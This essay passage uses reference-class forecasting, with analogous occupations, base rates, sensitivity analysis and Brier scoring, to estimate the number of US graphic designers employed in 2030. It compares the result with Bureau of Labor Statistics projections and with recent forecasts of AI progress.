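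Using more cases also seems to help. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012) found that investors made better private-equity decisions with a reference class than with a few analogies they already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise in which a private-equity group expected an investment to return about 50 per cent. The group then looked up the most similar past investments and found they had returned less than half as much.

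Lovallo and colleagues also forecast film revenue, and their method beat regression models. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo explains that people rated how similar each film was to 40 others, using little more than a poster and a line or two of description. The head of a major studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he usually compared a new film with one other, and never with more than two.

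The evidence from large public projects is weaker than it first appears. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami had about 55 students predict how many of its aims a disguised space mission would achieve. With five possible answers, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Students were right 22.6 per cent of the time unaided and 27.3 per cent with a simplified form of structured analogies. But fewer students took part the second time, and the percentages match 12 students out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the number of right answers probably didn't rise.

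Groups that discussed their analogies did much better, at 57.1 per cent, but that figure probably represents only four of seven groups. They also had two hours and an internet connection, while students working alone had 5 minutes to forecast unaided and 15 to forecast with analogies. Working together did not help in Green and Armstrong's test.

These tests suggest that listing and rating several cases is better than arguing from one favourite. None of the tests concerned occupations, so they don't show how accurate the resulting forecast will be for jobs.

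### American graphic designers in 2030

Graphic designers are a good occupation to try this on, because image generators do part of their work and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted them for decades. Its survey excludes the self-employed. The table uses the Bureau's own pages for *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* and May 2023, and takes newer Bureau results from copies in *Graphic Designers salary* and Office Blues' *Graphic Designers Salary*.

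| May | Graphic designers employed | Pay at the 90th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 178,530 | 1.76 |
| 2011 | 191,550 | 1.76 |
| 2023 | 212,720 | 1.71 |
| 2024 | 214,260 | 1.68 |
| 2025 | 197,830 | 1.67 |

The number of designers fell by 7.7 per cent in the last year. The Bureau put the sampling error of the 2023 count at 0.7 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

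The forecast is for May 2030, five years after the latest count. It needs outcomes that leave no room for argument later:

- **Little change or growth:** at least 178,000 designers, a fall of 10 per cent at most.
- **Moderate fall:** between 138,500 and 178,000, a fall of 10 to 30 per cent.
- **Large fall:** fewer than 138,500, a fall of more than 30 per cent.

The next step is to choose past cases with usable headcounts and rate their similarity from 0 to 10. The ratings below are illustrative, and another forecaster would choose different ones. Dividing each rating by the total of 25 gives weights that sum to one. Most of the records cover more than five years, so the table shows what the change over five years would be at a steady rate. For example, the number of bank tellers fell by 51 per cent in the twelve years after 2010, which is equivalent to a fall of about 25 per cent in five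 years.

| Past case | Change in five years | Outcome | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, 1980–2018 | Down 5% | Little change | 7 | 0.28 |
| Cinema musicians, from 1928 | Down about 50% in two years | Large fall | 6 | 0.24 |
| Photographers, 2004–2025 | Up 3% | Little change | 5 | 0.20 |
| Bank tellers, 2010–2022 | Down 25% | Moderate fall | 4 | 0.16 |
| Local reporters, since 2002 | Down 26% | Moderate fall | 3 | 0.12 |

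Accounting clerks get the highest rating because computers took over their routine work and left them the harder problems. Designers also do a lot that is hard to automate, such as working out what a client wants. Cinema musicians come next because their employers could replace them with a finished product almost at once. Reporters get the lowest rating because they lost the advertising that paid for them, while their work stayed as laborious as before.

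Adding up the weights gives a 48 per cent chance of little change, 28 per cent of a moderate fall and 24 per cent of a large one.

These cases have two problems. The forecaster already knows how each case ended, which can influence the ratings, so it would be better to give raters descriptions with the outcomes removed. The records for tellers and reporters also begin around the time their jobs started to disappear. A forecaster who started the tellers' record in 1970 would have put them in the category for little change or growth.

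### Adding the base rate

Five cases are too few to rely on alone, so they should be combined with a wider base rate. The Bureau's November 2024 list of 18 occupations it considered likely to be affected by AI is a better source for this than the base rate of elimination, which covers forty years or more. According to the Daily Herald, the three largest falls among the 18 between May 2022 and May 2025 were 26.2, 20.8 and 13.2 per cent.

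If those falls continued at the same rate for five years, they would reach about 40, 32 and 21 per cent. Two of the 18 occupations (11 per cent) would then have had a large fall, and at least one a moderate fall. Some of the other 15 would probably lose more than 10 per cent too. A reasonable base rate might therefore be 70 per cent for little change, 20 per cent for a moderate fall and 10 per cent for a large one.

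The forecaster then adjusts the forecast once, because AI is getting cheaper faster than the earlier technologies did and affects more occupations at the same time. Here, that moves 10 percentage points of probability from little change to the two kinds of fall.

| | Little change or growth | Moderate fall | Large fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Base rate | 70% | 20% | 10% |
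| Half of each | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| Adjusted for speed and breadth | 49% | 29% | 22% |

The size of the adjustment is a guess, and a forecaster can easily count the same thing twice. Someone who rated cinema musicians as a similar case because they lost their jobs quickly has already allowed for speed. The base rate also comes from years when companies were already using AI. Both are reasons to keep the adjustment small.

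### How far other weights move the answer

Two other forecasters could reasonably weigh the same five cases differently. One thinks it matters most whether buyers accept what the machine makes, and so gives cinema musicians a weight of 0.50. The other thinks designers are mostly paid for judgement, and so gives accounting clerks 0.40, photographers 0.30 and cinema musicians only 0.06. Both use the same base rate and adjustment.

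| Weighting | Little change or growth | Moderate fall | Large fall | Average forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 29% | 22% | 167,000 |
| Buyers accept the machine's version | 38% | 27% | 35% | 156,000 |
| Designers are paid for judgement | 60% | 27% | 13% | 176,000 |

The last column assumes an average change of zero for the first outcome, a loss of 20 per cent for the second and a loss of 45 per cent for the third.

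The chance of a large fall in employment ranges from 13 to 35 per cent. Without the base rate and the adjustment, it would have ranged from 6 to 50 per cent. The result depends heavily on the choice of weights, so reporting only one set makes it look more certain than it is. In all three forecasts, employment is more likely to fall by over 10 per cent than to grow by that much, but this is partly because employment didn't grow quickly in any of the chosen cases.

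### Whether designers' pay will become more unequal

The forecast also needs a measure of tiering. The ratio of 90th-percentile pay to median pay works well because it rises when pay grows faster at the top than in the middle. It has fallen since 2011, so there is no sign of tiering yet.

The tiering rule also predicts little change, because designers could already send their work anywhere before 2022. A forecaster might therefore give a 15 per cent chance that the ratio is back to 1.76 or higher by May 2030.

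The ratio could fall even if ordinary designers weren't doing well, because the median also rises when the lowest-paid leave the occupation. Adobe's *Economic state of creative professions*, which uses the Bureau's data, finds that the median graphic designer's earnings fell 1.2 per cent after inflation between 2015 and 2025.

Inequality could also grow between occupations. Adobe puts median pay in 2025 at $104,000 for web and digital interface designers and $62,960 for graphic designers. If well-paid designers change their job titles, they are no longer counted in the figures for graphic designers. Adobe also reports that web designers' real pay rose by 17.8 per cent over the decade, but that comparison is doubtful because the Bureau had no separate category for them in 2015.

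### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how close a set of forecast probabilities came to what happened. The outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the others as 0. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

If designers' employment changes little, the original forecast scores

(1 − 0.49)² + (0 − 0.29)² + (0 − 0.22)² = 0.39

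If it falls moderately, the score is 0.79, and if it falls a lot, 0.93. Giving each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.67 whatever happened. The forecast would do better than that only if little changed, because it gave each of the other two outcomes less than a one-third chance.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the original probabilities but reports that little change is certain. The score will be a perfect 0 if little changes and 2 otherwise, which gives an expected score of 1.02. Reporting the original probabilities would give an expected score of 0.63.

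One result can't show which weighting was best. If employment fell by half, the forecaster who emphasised cinema musicians would score 0.64 and the one who emphasised judgement 1.19, but the first might only have been lucky. A fair test would apply the same method to dozens of occupations.

Forecasters don't have to wait until 2030 to learn something. These counts would put designers on a steady path to each outcome:

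| | May 2026 | May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| On course for little change or growth | Above 194,000 | Above 190,000 |
| On course for a large fall | Below 184,000 | Below 172,000 |

The May 2026 count should come out in 2027 and the next one in 2028. Suppose the first is below 184,000. A forecaster might think a count that low has a 60 per cent chance if a large fall is under way, 30 per cent if a moderate fall is, and 10 per cent if employment will end up changing little. Multiplying each original probability by the matching figure, then rescaling the results to sum to one, raises the chance of a large fall from 22 to 49 per cent.

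The survey pools answers from three years, so a sudden fall may take time to show up. It also misses freelancers, whom clients can drop first. Within a year, a forecaster could check whether companies are advertising fewer junior design jobs and whether freelance sites list fewer simple commissions. After two years, the forecaster could check whether the number of web and interface designers has grown as the number of graphic designers has fallen. If it has, some of the loss may only be a change of job title, as probably happened with Edinburgh's landscape painters.

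### The official projection

The Bureau itself expects a much milder change. Its *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, forecasts that jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media will grow by 1.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5 per cent for all jobs. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) quotes the Bureau's view that generative AI "may limit demand for some jobs" in this group.

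O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends* gives the previous year's projection for graphic designers, a rise of 2 per cent from 265,900 in 2024 to 271,500 in 2034. These totals are higher than the survey's because they include the self-employed. If the number of employees had followed the same path, it would reach about 217,000 in 2030. After the fall in 2025, reaching that number would take growth of almost 10 per cent in five years.

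The Bureau answers a slightly different question. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it explains that it assumes technology will progress about as it has in the past and adjusts for new developments only when the evidence is convincing. It describes the result as what would happen under those assumptions, not as a forecast, and acknowledges that AI may make progress faster than before.

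Its earlier projections for designers were somewhat too high. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Graphic Designers* reproduces a projection that the 266,300 jobs in 2016 would grow by 5 per cent by 2026, but the number had hardly changed by 2024. O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends* gives a projection of 3 per cent growth in the decade after 2022, but the occupation lost about 5,000 jobs in the first two years. These errors were small, though, and a forecast of little change from 2016 to 2024 would have been far more accurate than a forecast of collapse.

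Employers are more pessimistic about designers than the Bureau is. Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* cites a World Economic Forum survey of over 1,000 employers, which ranked graphic designer as the 11th fastest-declining job up to 2030 and placed interface designers among the fastest-growing. The college, which teaches design, argues that a job title can decline without the discipline declining. That may be true, but fewer people with the title would still lower the official count of graphic designers.

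### What recent AI forecasts got wrong

People who relied on past trends have recently done badly at predicting AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

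Some of the errors were very large. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the top AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the best AI scored 40.7. But on another test, Cybench, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

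Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on total employment or GDP. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but not how quickly the economy would change. This supports using past occupations to forecast jobs even when past trends are a poor guide to what AI can do. It doesn't support complacency about any single occupation, because losing every graphic design job in America would hardly change total employment.

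The forecast for designers could go wrong in the same way Todd says his own forecasts did. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Giving a base rate half the weight is the same kind of compromise. It is sensible with only one bad year of data, but if the counts for 2026 and 2027 both fall by another 7 per cent, the forecaster should give the base rate much less weight.
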